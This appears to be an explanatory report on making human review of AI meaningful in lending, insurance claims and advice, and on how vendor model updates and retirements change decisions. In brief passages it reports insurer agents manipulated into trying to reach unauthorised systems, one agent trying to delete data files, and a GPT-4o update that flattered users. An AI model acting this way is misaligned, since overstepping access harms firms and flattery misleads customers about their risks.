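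The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager who tells a new claims handler to clear the backlog can assume the handler won't do it by rejecting every claim, but can't assume that of an agent.

For each level of the Mills Review's scale from operator to observer, Mills also describes what tends to go wrong, which helps a firm decide what to test. The claims examples here are illustrations:

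| Level | Person's role | In a claims department | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A handler asks AI to summarise the policy wording | Inaccurate output, and too much reliance on it |
| 2 | Collaborator | A handler and AI work through the repair quotes together | Over-reliance and weak challenge |
| 3 | Consultant | AI recommends paying, and the handler decides | Over-reliance and weak challenge |
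| 4 | Approver | AI prepares the payment, and the handler authorises it | Badly chosen permissions and safeguards |
| 5 | Observer | AI pays claims within set limits, and a manager watches the results | Unclear accountability, and decisions that are hard to audit or put right |

Mills expects firms to automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse and to keep stronger controls for actions that are high in value or matter to the customer's outcome. The same system may therefore need different oversight when it rejects a claim than when it pays one. An insurer that wrongly pays a $300 claim loses $300, but wrongly rejecting a claim for kitchen repairs may leave the policyholder without a working kitchen for months.

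### Four ways to use reviewers

A firm has four main options. Reviewers can approve every case, decide the cases the firm refers to them, check a sample of finished decisions, or look only at cases that customers appeal.

| | Credit | Insurance claims | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | Workable for large or unusual loans, too expensive for most small ones | Suits rejections and large claims, slow for small payments | The normal arrangement where an adviser signs each recommendation |
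| Referral | Puts reviewers where the score is least decisive, but misses confident errors | Can follow the type of case: large sums, conflicting documents, proposed rejections | Can pick out clients whose answers contradict each other |
| Sampling | Finds errors outside the band, but most of the affected customers stay uncorrected unless the firm reopens similar files | Good for checking small payments and AI summaries | Finds patterns in automated advice, perhaps after clients have lost money |
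| Appeal only | Cheap, but depends on refused applicants complaining | Policyholders notice a rejection but may not know that it is wrong | Weak, because a client may not discover an unsuitable portfolio for years |

For consumer loans, a small team would probably do best to review referred cases, check a random sample of the automatic decisions, and hear appeals from anyone the lender refuses. An insurer could pay small claims automatically and have a handler approve every rejection. A robo-adviser that can't afford to have an adviser sign each recommendation could refer contradictory cases to one before it buys anything. An example is a saver who has a high tolerance for risk but needs her money in two years.

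Even a small sample can be informative. If reviewers re-examine 300 randomly chosen automatic decisions and find no errors, the lender can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. (The rule of thumb for this upper limit is three divided by the sample size.) But the decisions outside the sample still count as automated in law.

### Setting the referral band

Reviewing a file is worth the money when the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer catches the error, times the cost of the error, exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose a review takes an underwriter twenty minutes and costs $15, an error costs $500, and underwriters catch 60% of errors. The lender breaks even when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, since 0.05 × 0.6 × $500 is $15. It should refer applications with scores at which the error rate is higher and can leave the rest automated.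 This calculation ignores correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change, so the true break-even error rate is somewhat higher.

Which refusals a lender should refer to a human reviewer depends heavily on whose costs it counts. Wrongly refusing a good borrower might lose the lender $200 in profit and make the borrower pay $800 more in interest elsewhere. If the lender counts only its own loss, it would refer a proposed refusal only if the AI were wrong at least 12.5% of the time. If it also counts the borrower's loss, that threshold falls to 2.5%. A lender that takes its duty to customers seriously will therefore refer many more refusals than approvals, and some may decide never to refuse anyone automatically.

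A firm can refer cases to a human reviewer for reasons other than the score. People improve on models mainly where little data exists, so a firm might refer applicants with thin credit records whatever their score. It might also refer files whose documents conflict. Vulnerable customers are harder to identify. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA has warned firms against relying too much on language models to spot signs of vulnerability without proper tests and safeguards. Staff and customers should be able to trigger a referral.

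The lender also has to choose whether to refer a fixed range of scores or a fixed share of applicants to underwriters. If it always refers scores between 6% and 12%, a model change can give the underwriters more files than they can handle. If it always refers the 12% of applicants nearest the cut-offs, the workload is steady, but in a bad month some doubtful files will be decided automatically.

### What the reviewer sees, and when

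Most systems show the reviewer the AI's recommendation first because it saves time. The reviewer then reads the file already knowing the suggested answer, which makes it easy to look for evidence that supports it. Firms can instead hide the recommendation until the reviewer has entered a provisional decision. This takes longer, and some reviewers will resent it, but it records what they would have decided alone.

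A compromise that takes less work is to hide the recommendation at first on a random tenth of referred files, which is 120 a month for the lender with 1,200 referrals. If reviewers refuse 40% of those files before they see the recommendation, and 55% of similar files when they see it from the start, the recommendation is changing their decisions, whether or not they notice.

Reviewers need the original evidence as well as the AI's account of it. In the kitchen claim, the plumber's invoice should open beside the summary, and each sentence of the summary should link to the passage it relies on. An insurer could also block a rejection until the handler has opened the documents. That doesn't prove that anyone read them, but handlers could no longer say the documents were hard to find. It also helps to show reviewers what the AI didn't have, such as bank statements that failed to load.

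A firm that buys its AI system can change only some of the review setup. In its June draft, the FSB suggested that buyers check how far a product allows effective oversight, and how much human oversight the vendor provides when it releases updates. If the vendor can't hide the recommendation or show the factors behind it, the firm may need to build its own screen, or have reviewers open the customer's file before they open the vendor's product.

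### Authority to override

Some reviewers can change any outcome, some need a colleague's agreement above a certain amount, and some can only recommend a change to a manager. Requiring a colleague's agreement is reasonable for large loans, where a second opinion costs little compared with the sum at risk. Where reviewers can only recommend, the manager is the real reviewer and needs the time and the documents.

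The FSB adds that reviewers need an incentive to intervene. A firm can easily discourage intervention by accident. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing takes a form, a reason and a supervisor's approval, a reviewer near the end of a shift will probably agree. Asking for a short reason in both cases removes most of the difference in effort.

Defaults create a similar imbalance. When an underwriter overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the decision is recorded as hers. If she follows the model and the borrower defaults, people tend to blame the model. A lender that wants honest overrides has to examine both kinds of default. It should also check some of her refusals, since a good borrower she turned away never appears in the default figures. The FSB's draft recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions, and a target for files reviewed per hour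 would undo most of their benefit.

### Time per case

A firm should work out how many reviewers it needs before it sets the width of the band. The lender refers 12% of 10,000 applications, which is 1,200 files. At 20 minutes each, they take 400 hours to review. If each reviewer has about 120 hours a month for files after holidays, training and meetings, the work requires 3.3 reviewers, so the lender needs four.

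If one of the four reviewers leaves and the lender doesn't hire a replacement, the remaining three have 360 hours, or 18 minutes a file. With two reviewers, it falls to 12 minutes. Nobody at the lender decided to shorten the review, and the procedure manual still gives 20 minutes.

Four reviewers may be too few even at full strength, because referrals aren't their only work. Checking 300 randomly selected automatic decisions takes another 100 hours. If 100 refused applicants ask for a review and each review takes 45 minutes, that adds 75 hours, and the planted-error tests described below add about 11. Including referrals, the total is 586 hours, which requires five reviewers.

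Having people approve every case would take 3,333 hours, or 28 reviewers. If the lender kept its original four reviewers, each application would get less than three minutes. Requiring human approval for every case can therefore produce worse review than sending people one file in eight.

The 20 minutes is an assumption, and the firm should check it by timing careful reviewers on a mix of real files. It should also decide in advance whether to make customers wait, borrow trained staff or refer fewer files when the queue grows. Without a plan, reviewers will probably speed up.

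### Recording reasons

A workable record combines a reason code with one sentence that points to the evidence, such as "income understated: see March and April bank statements". Codes are easy to count, and free text captures reasons that no code covers. A reviewer who has read the file can write that sentence in a few seconds, but one who hasn't will find it hard.

The record should also include the AI's output and the version that produced it, any provisional view the reviewer gave, the final decision, and the documents the reviewer opened. Later the firm can add what happened to the customer. In the US, the lender also needs the reasons for the adverse action notice. If an underwriter refuses an applicant because her payslips don't match her bank statements, a notice based only on the model's factors would give the wrong reason.

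The FSB's draft recommends that firms track overrides, look for patterns and use them to improve both the AI and the review. If half of all overrides concern self-employed applicants, the model probably handles irregular income badly, and the lender could refer all such applicants until it fixes the problem. The code alone isn't enough, because the pattern might also come from one underwriter's bias against self-employed people.

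### Triggers for escalation and shutdown

Firms that use AI responsibly have clearly defined escalation triggers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's account of the good practice the FCA published in October. The FSB prefers firms to set their thresholds before they see results, with levels for acceptable performance, results that need investigation and significant problems. A manager who sets a threshold after seeing a bad week's results will be tempted to choose one that those results meet.

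The lender needs to know how much its refusal rate varies by chance. It handles about 2,300 applications a week, so if it normally refuses 25%, chance alone would typically move the weekly rate by about 0.9 percentage points. A one-point change could easily be chance, but a three-point change is very unlikely to be. The lender might investigate at two points and stop automatic refusals at four. The cause may be a change in the applicants rather than the model, but the lender can find that out while automatic refusals are on hold.

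Refusal rates don't show changes that cancel out, such as forty new refusals and forty new approvals, so triggers should also include a jump in overrides, a rise in errors among the sampled files and a cluster of similar complaints. Reviewers also need a way to report that something looks odd before it shows up in the figures.

A shutdown is only useful if the firm can carry on without the system. Four reviewers can handle about 1,440 files a month at 20 minutes each. If the lender switched its model off entirely, one month's applications would take them almost seven months. Sending them only the automatic refusals, say 2,000 files, would still add 667 hours of work. The lender therefore needs a fallback, such as a simple scorecard it has already tested or a decision to pause new lending for a few days. The FSB's draft allows for gradual steps from automatic to human operation as well as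 a complete stop. Whichever it chooses, the lender should name a person and a deputy who can act on a Sunday, and it should rehearse the procedure.

Agents need triggers attached to their actions as well as their results. The FSB's draft suggests prohibiting some actions outright and requiring approval for others. For payments it mentions human or dual authorisation above a certain value, and having a person carry out the transaction instead of giving the agent direct access to the payment system. For an agent that handles the kitchen claim, the insurer might set these limits:

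- It may read the policy, compare repair quotes and write to the plumber without asking.
- It must ask before it pays more than $1,000, pays anyone other than the policyholder, or rejects any part of the claim.
- It may never change a customer's bank details or delete a document.

The insurer should then try to make the agent break those rules. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The rules also go out of date. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or prompts. For example, if someone connects the claims agent to the company's email marketing system,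 none of the three rules covers it.

### A route for customers to appeal

An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision. The reviewer should read what the customer says before looking at the AI's recommendation, because otherwise the appeal starts from the conclusion the customer is disputing. Customers should be able to appeal by phone as well as online, and the refusal letter should explain how. The FCA has criticised firms whose inflexible automated processes create barriers for vulnerable customers.

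The firm can also learn about its errors from appeals, but only for the customers who complain. Suppose a lender refuses 2,500 people a month, 100 of them appeal, and it reverses 40 of those decisions. It can't apply that 40% to everyone else, but it can pick 100 refusals at random from the 2,400 people who didn't appeal and review them the same way. If the reviewers would reverse eight of them, the best estimate is that the lender wrongly refused about 190 people who never complained. With a sample of 100, the true number could be anywhere from about 100 to 360, and even the low end is more than twice the number of successful appeals.

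A firm can instead review certain refusals without waiting for a request, such as all those close to the cut-off. This costs more, but it reaches people who don't know they can complain or don't expect complaining to help.

### What the override rate can and can't show

Firms usually judge their reviewers by the override rate because they already have it. Dividing that rate by the AI's error rate gives the largest share of errors the reviewers could have caught. For example, if the AI is wrong in 10% of the 1,200 referred files, there are 120 errors. If reviewers override 3% of the files, they change 36 decisions. Even if every override fixes an error, they catch only 30% of the errors, and at least 84 reach customers.

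The limit is only as reliable as the estimate of the error rate, which can't be worked out from loan defaults alone. An applicant with a 7% chance of default may default even though approving her was right, and nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. A practical method is to have two or three senior underwriters decide a random sample of referred files without seeing the AI's recommendation, and to count an error when they agree on a decision that differs from it. This method is slow, and the underwriters can also be wrong.

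Without such an estimate, a low override rate proves very little. Each row of this table has the same 36 overrides in 1,200 files:

| | AI errors before review | Errors that reviewers catch | Good decisions that reviewers spoil | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, excellent reviewers | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor AI, weak reviewers | 120 | 30 | 6 | 96 |
| Very good AI, harmful reviewers | 12 | 6 | 30 | 36 |

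A manager who sees only the 3% override rate can't tell these cases apart. In the middle row, the lender needs to retrain its reviewers and probably the model, while in the last row it would do better without reviewers. Setting a target for overrides makes things worse, since a reviewer can reach a 5% target by overriding files at random.

### Planting errors

A firm can test directly whether reviewers catch errors by giving them files that contain known errors. The lender takes closed files on which senior underwriters agree about the right answer, removes the names, reverses the AI's recommendation without changing the evidence, and mixes the files into the normal queue. The insurer might delete the sentence about corrosion from the claim summary but leave it in the plumber's invoice. The advice firm could use a draft that overlooks the client's two-year deadline.

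The reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not when. The software has to stop any planted decision from reaching a customer. Planted files should be rare, or reviewers will become more alert than they normally are. If the lender spreads 100 of them over a quarter, they make up less than 3% of the roughly 3,600 files reviewers handle.

Suppose the reviewers catch 62 of the 100. Their true catch rate is probably not exactly 62%, because they might have caught 57 or 68 in a different hundred files. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 71%, so the lender can say that its reviewers catch more than half of errors like these and miss more than a quarter. The increase from 58 last quarter is too small to show that they have improved.

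| Planted errors | Caught | Likely range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 45% to 80% |
| 100 | 62 | 52% to 71% |
| 400 | 248 | 57% to 67% |

If 100 planted errors are split among four reviewers, each reviewer sees about 25, which is too few to rank the reviewers. A manager who disciplines the reviewer who caught 13 and praises the one who caught 18 is mostly reacting to luck.

The lender should also include untouched files from the same archive, because a reviewer who overrides everything catches every planted error. If reviewers override 62 of 100 files with planted errors and 5 of 100 untouched files, they can tell the two apart, but if they override 50 of the untouched files, they are close to guessing.

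A firm can check the planted test and the override rate against each other. If reviewers catch 62% of errors and the AI is wrong in 10% of files, they would override at least 6% of files. If they override only 3%, the AI is wrong in at most about 5%. If the senior underwriters' panel still puts the figure at 10%, either the panel is too strict or the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Reviewers may also have learned to recognise the planted files, for instance because the dates are old.

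Planted tests can't measure how well reviewers talk to applicants, because reviewers can't phone the applicant in a closed file. The lending studies found that some of the best human contributions came from talking to applicants, so a lender that relies on phone calls should also listen to some of the calls.

### Signs of nominal review in the records

The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate when people approve an agent's recommendations every time, and also when they override so often that the system seems to be badly out of line. Several other patterns in the records should prompt questions, although most of them can have an innocent explanation:

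- Reviewers finish files much faster than a careful colleague could read them, or sign off dozens in the same minute. Some may be duplicates or withdrawn applications.
- The system log shows that they never opened the bank statements or the invoice. They may have read copies elsewhere.
- The same sentence appears as the reason in file after file. Routine cases do resemble each other, but not word for word over months.
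- Overrides fall as the queue grows towards the end of the month. Easier files might arrive then, though this is usually a sign of too little time.
- Reviewers agree with the AI as often on the doubtful scores as on the clear ones. A well-chosen band may contain only doubtful scores, so the lender should compare them with its random sample.
- Agreement is far higher when reviewers see the recommendation first than when the system hides it.
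- Managers reverse most overrides, or reviewers override only after a customer complains. It is hard to think of a good explanation for either.

When the records look suspicious, the firm can take twenty files that the reviewer decided last month, remove the AI's recommendation and the outcome, and ask the reviewer to decide each one again. If eight decisions change, those files may have been close calls, which a second reviewer can check. If the second reviewer finds them easy, the first reviewer probably accepted the AI's recommendations without judging the files independently.

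## How a vendor's model change alters customer decisions

In each of these tests, reviewers worked with a single version of the AI. The vendor can replace that version the next day, and the product's name, screens and price may stay the same.

### Eight kinds of change

The table shows the usual position of a firm that buys its AI. A contract can improve that position, and a large bank can often negotiate better terms than a small credit union.

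| Change | Does the firm hear about it? | Can it refuse? | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor retrains a score | Usually for major releases, less often for small ones | Only if the vendor keeps the old version running | Approvals or referrals move, or individual outcomes change while the totals stay level |
| A new version takes over an unchanged name | Often only afterwards | Yes, by asking for a dated version, if one exists | Different answers to the same file, with no error message |
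| The developer retires a version | Usually, weeks or months ahead, though the notice may go to the vendor | No, it can only choose when to move | Requests fail, or another model answers them |
| The vendor or developer alters the instructions or safety filters | Rarely | Rarely, unless the firm writes the instructions itself | Shorter or blander text, missing details, refusals to answer |
| A data source changes | Sometimes, from the data supplier | Seldom | Scores shift for the customers whom the data covers |
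| The serving software changes | Seldom, unless a fault becomes public | No | Odd errors that come and go |
| An existing product gains an AI feature | In release notes that few people read | Often, by switching it off | Staff start relying on text that nobody at the firm has tested |
| The vendor switches its own supplier | If the contract requires it | If the contract allows it, or by leaving | Tone, format and accuracy may all shift at once |

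A vendor retrains a score by refitting it to more recent loans. If borrowers with high card balances have lately defaulted more often, the new score will give balances more weight, and an applicant's estimated chance of default might rise from 5.8% to 6.3%. With the cut-offs in the loan example, she would have received automatic approval in May but would have to wait for an underwriter in June, although nothing about her had changed.

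Products built on language models send standing instructions with every request, such as "condense this claim into half a page". A vendor can edit these instructions in minutes. If it shortens the summary to five lines to save money, the summary may omit a plumber's remark about corrosion. Safety filters, which block text that the developer considers harmful, can also remove evidence. A stricter filter on violence might remove the description of an assault from an injury claim, so the claims handler would read about an injury with no apparent cause.

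A score can also change because its inputs change. If a credit bureau starts counting deferred-payment loans, people who use many of them look more indebted, even though the scoring formula is the same. For about three weeks from 17 March 2022, a coding error on an older system at Equifax, one of the three large US bureaus, miscalculated some of the figures used in credit scores. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores moved by 25 points or more, and that a shift didn't necessarily change a lender's decision. But a lender that refused everyone below 600 could have turned away an applicant whose correct score was 620. In January 2025 the CFPB fined Equifax $15 million for mishandling disputes and for the faulty code.

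A new AI feature is the easiest change to refuse, if someone notices it. When a vendor switches model suppliers, the change is harder to spot. An insurer's contract and screens stay the same while a different company's model starts reading its claims, perhaps because that model was cheaper.

### How long a pinned version lasts

A pinned version is a fixed, dated copy of a model that the firm keeps using until it chooses to move or the developer retires the copy. The firm's software requests the model by its dated name instead of a general name that the developer can point at a newer model. Google, for example, moved the general name for its latest fast model to a different model in January 2026 and to another in May, so a claims product using that name would have changed models twice in four months without anyone editing the product.

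US mortgage lenders relied for years on versions of the FICO credit score that were around two decades old. Language models are withdrawn much sooner, and the notice customers get varies by developer. The table draws on the policies of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which sells models from OpenAI and other companies through its cloud. It also uses Google's release notes and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which covers the Claude models. Microsoft's entry reflects its policy in May 2026.

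| | Notice | What happens on the date | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for general models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews | Requests fail | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, shutdown on 22 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | Retirement date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Requests fail, or Microsoft upgrades the customer, depending on the customer's set-up | Two GPT-4o versions became GPT-5.1 on 31 March 2026 |
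| Google, service for developers | Varies | For several recent models, a newer model answers instead | Gemini 3.7 Flash: released on 13 August 2026, replaced on 8 October |

Customers don't always get the stated minimum notice. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, even though their names don't mark them as previews or specialised variants. OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to retire models sooner for safety, security or compliance reasons. A customer that badly needs more time may be able to buy dedicated capacity from OpenAI, but Microsoft grants no extensions.

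The deploying firm may get much less notice than the table suggests, because the developer notifies whoever holds the account. Suppose an insurer's claims product runs on a Claude model. Anthropic emails the notice to the software vendor, which takes 35 days to choose a replacement and adapt its instructions, leaving the insurer 25 days to try it on its own claims. A reseller in the chain can shorten the time further. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, gives 14 days' notice as standard, though it may adjust this for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

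Vendors also differ in whether they let customers choose the replacement model. Make, a workflow software company, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any step using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date, and told them to choose another model. Those customers knew which model they were using. A vendor that doesn't show which model its product uses makes that choice for its customers.

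Retiring a model also makes old decisions harder to examine. Anthropic shut down the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. If that model summarised a claim in October 2026 and the policyholder disputes the decision in 2028, the insurer can't run the file through it again and will have to rely on whatever it saved at the time.

### When another model answers

If a vendor shuts down a model and requests start to fail, the firm is likely to notice. This may inconvenience a claims department, but its handlers can open the invoices and carry on. If the vendor instead replaces the model automatically, there is no interruption, so the firm may not realise that the model has changed.

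Eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began answering requests for it with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning of the switch. Customers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a little more warning. On 18 September 2026 Google told them that the 2.5 models weren't deprecated and would run until further notice, but it deprecated 2.5 Pro on 2 November and began sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

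In June, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the recommended successor to 2.5 Pro, but the eventual replacement was a different model. A vendor that spent the summer testing 3.1 Pro Preview could still have switched to it. If the vendor did nothing, its clients got the replacement on 1 December, even though the vendor may never have tried it.

The insurer's records can become wrong at the same time. If its log stores only the name of the model its software requested, Gemini 2.5 Pro will be listed as the source of a summary that Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote on 2 December. Any explanation based on that log would describe the wrong model, so a firm should save the name of the model that answered, wherever the service reports it.

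By contrast, requests for a retired model on Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, typically returned an error in May 2026. The retirement of a Gemini model could therefore affect two insurers that used it differently, depending on which Google service their vendors had chosen.

For some types of deployment, Microsoft lets customers choose whether the model upgrades automatically when a new default version appears, only when the old version retires, or never. If they choose never, the service stops working on the retirement date. A firm that has not tested the new version by then must choose between an untested model and an outage. The outage is probably the better risk for claim summaries, since people can read the documents themselves, but it may not be for a fraud check on thousands of payments an hour.

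Even a careful customer can find a replacement model hard to test in advance. When Microsoft moved the two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1 in March 2026, GPT-5.1 hadn't previously been available on the regional service they ran on. A bank could have tested it on Microsoft's global service, but a bank that used the regional service to keep customer data in one place would have needed test files without that data.

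### What a pinned version doesn't hold still

Pinning keeps the model itself the same, but the vendor's instructions, filters, data and serving software can still change, as can the settings the vendor is allowed to use.

Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's wording varies from run to run. An insurer's vendor might set it low so that two summaries of the same claim come out much alike. Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its service dated 21 October 2026, and a request that still includes it gets an error, so the vendor finds out at once. Google Cloud ignores the vendor's value for two models released in July 2026, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, so the vendor's summaries may start to vary more without anyone being told why.

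Some products don't let customers pin a model version. An adviser who uses ChatGPT in a browser gets whichever models OpenAI provides there. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business customers kept it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. A firm that reached the same model through its own software can use it until January 2027.

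### Faults that the developers' own tests missed

The best-documented case of a vendor quickly reversing a model change is OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025. The update, rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and sometimes urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff could see the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout that week used the old model, the update, the update with new instructions and then the old model again, all under the same name.

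OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected users to find it subtle. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. An advice firm that judged its assistant by client satisfaction could make the same mistake, since clients may well enjoy an assistant that agrees with them.

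Anthropic's problems later that year came from its serving software, which runs a model on the developer's computers and passes each request to a machine. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different use. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a bug in the software that translates the model's calculations for its chips, sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the model's choices. Anthropic hadn't released a new version of any of the models, so pinning a version would not have helped customers.

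The misrouting began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine adjustment on 29 August greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% for customers using the model through Amazon's cloud and was below 0.0004% on Google's. A user's requests also tended to return to the same faulty server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

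An insurer would have struggled to catch the fault early. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, a daily check of 50 summaries has about a two-in-three chance of finding no faulty ones (0.992 to the power of 50). At 16%, the same check would almost certainly find several. Anthropic itself took weeks to find and fix the fault. Users began complaining in early August, the company opened an investigation late that month, and it fixed the routing on 4 September, though the fix did not reach some platforms until two weeks later. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company now plans to run quality checks continuously on the live service.

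A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, about what random guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5 improved. The paper's first draft tested only primes, and critics pointed out that a model could appear to get much worse on such a test merely by changing its usual guess. The final figures come from a test with a balanced mix of primes and other numbers.

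An update to a language model can break a customer's system by changing the format of the model's answers. "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as written dropped from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, largely because the newer version wrapped the code in extra formatting. OpenAI replaced both versions long ago, but a claims system that expects only a repair cost from a language model could fail in the same way if an update makes the model add a sentence of explanation.

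### 10,000 loan applications under two versions

Lenders rarely publish how many customers a vendor's update has affected, so this example uses an invented lender. It receives 10,000 applications a month, and its vendor retrains the scoring model. The counts below show the decisions that would result from applying a single cut-off to the score, before any underwriter reviews them.

| | New version approves | New version refuses | Total |
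|---|---|---|---|
| Old version approves | 5,100 | 1,100 | 6,200 |
| Old version refuses | 400 | 3,400 | 3,800 |
| Total | 5,500 | 4,500 | 10,000 |

The new version refuses 1,100 people whom the old one would have approved, and approves 400 whom the old one would have refused. These 1,500 people, 15% of applicants, are the swap set, meaning the customers whose outcome differs between two model versions. A manager who compares only total approvals sees a fall of 700, less than half the number of people affected.

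The lender can move the cut-off until it approves 6,200 people again, but 1,200 applicants a month will still get a different answer from the one the old version would have given. In this example, the lender approves 700 more people, of whom 500 come from the 1,100 new refusals and 200 are people whom both versions had refused at the original cut-off. That leaves 600 people whom only the old version would approve and 600 whom only the new one approves.

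Changing the cut-off can't undo this because the update raised estimated risk for applicants as a whole and also changed the order in which the score ranks them. A looser cut-off offsets the overall increase, but no cut-off can restore the old order. If the vendor had merely added one percentage point to everyone's estimate, moving the cut-off by one point would have given every applicant the same decision as before.

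The lender had a warning because refusals rose by seven points. But a vendor might rescale the new score before release to avoid a sudden jump in refusals for its clients, and then an alarm based on the refusal rate would not go off.

The new version may well be better, but the lender would need to test it against known outcomes to find out. Even if it is, someone who was approved for a car loan in May, put off buying the car and reapplied in June could be refused with the same income and debts. In the US, her adverse action notice has to give the reasons for the refusal under the new version.

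### Fewer minutes for each referred file

Underwriters may first notice the update when their queue gets longer. The lender still refers everyone whose chance of default falls between 6% and 12%, but the new version places more applicants in that range, so referrals rise from 1,200 to 1,800 a month. The lender's four reviewers together have 480 hours a month for files, which is now 16 minutes per file instead of the 20 the procedure allows. Keeping to 20 minutes would take a fifth reviewer.

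If the lender can't hire another underwriter quickly, it could let the queue grow, narrow the band of scores that it sends for human review, or accept faster reviews. If it narrows the band to the 1,440 files that four people can handle, it will decide 360 applications by score alone, although its own rules would have sent them to a person. Faster reviews are the most likely outcome because nobody has to choose them, and they would come while the underwriters are still learning where the new version goes wrong.

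An update can also reduce the number of cases referred to human reviewers. If a new version gives more extreme scores, referrals might fall from 1,200 to 700 a month. Reviewers would have plenty of time for each file, and a manager might welcome the saving. But a person would no longer review the other 500 applicants each month, and their more extreme scores may not be justified.

### An advice assistant that changes its wording

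When a model writes text, there may be no approval rate or queue to monitor. Suppose an advice firm's assistant drafts a letter to a saver with a $20,000 house deposit. Under the old model, the letter warned that the portfolio could lose a fifth of its value in a bad year, about $4,000. Under the new one, it says that returns are not guaranteed and that past performance is no guide to the future. Both letters recommend the same 60% in shares and would pass an automatic check for a risk warning, but the new one omits how much she could lose.

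Wording can also become too cautious. A replacement model may write longer, more hedged summaries or leave out data fields without causing crashes or raising error rates, according to a summary of Microsoft's migration guidance by the technology news site news.baeke.info (2026). If the $4,000 warning moves from the first paragraph of the letter to the ninth, the saver is less likely to read it.

An assistant that became more agreeable, as GPT-4o did, could do more damage. When the saver says losses don't worry her, it might compliment her on her long-term outlook instead of pointing out that she needs the money in two years. The adviser would have to notice what was missing from a pleasant, fluent draft. An adviser who missed it and signed would probably make the saver trust the draft more, as the bankers did with customers in the German savings bank experiment.

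## What the vendor answers for, and what the contract should secure

If an update removes the warning about losses from an adviser's letters, the advice firm has to put things right with its clients. The vendor may also have broken a law that applies to it directly, and may owe the firm money under their contract. But few laws make a vendor compensate a customer for a bad financial decision, so the contract usually determines how much of the cost the vendor bears.

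### The provider's duties under the AI Act

The AI Act calls a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name a "provider". From 2 December 2027, the provider of a credit-scoring system sold in the EU must manage the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works and write instructions for the lender. Before selling the system, the provider must also assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring and for life and health insurance pricing, no outside body checks this assessment. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the same maximum applies to a lender that breaks its own duties under the Act.

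According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover can now use simplified technical documentation and face lower fines, concessions the Act used to reserve for even smaller companies. Many scoring vendors are probably that small, so a lender that hopes to use the vendor's technical file for its own checks may find that it lacks detail.

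The Act requires a provider to assess a system again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

If a vendor states in its original assessment that it will refit its score to newer loans every quarter, using the same data fields and staying within stated accuracy limits, those refits are not substantial modifications. If the vendor later adds applicants' bank transactions to the score, it probably has to reassess the system, because the new data raises new questions about quality and bias.

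The test therefore doesn't depend on how many customers a change affects. Like the update in the previous section, a planned refit could give 1,500 of 10,000 applicants a different result, and it still wouldn't require a new assessment. The vendor's instructions must describe the changes it planned in advance, and a lender should read that description before it signs.

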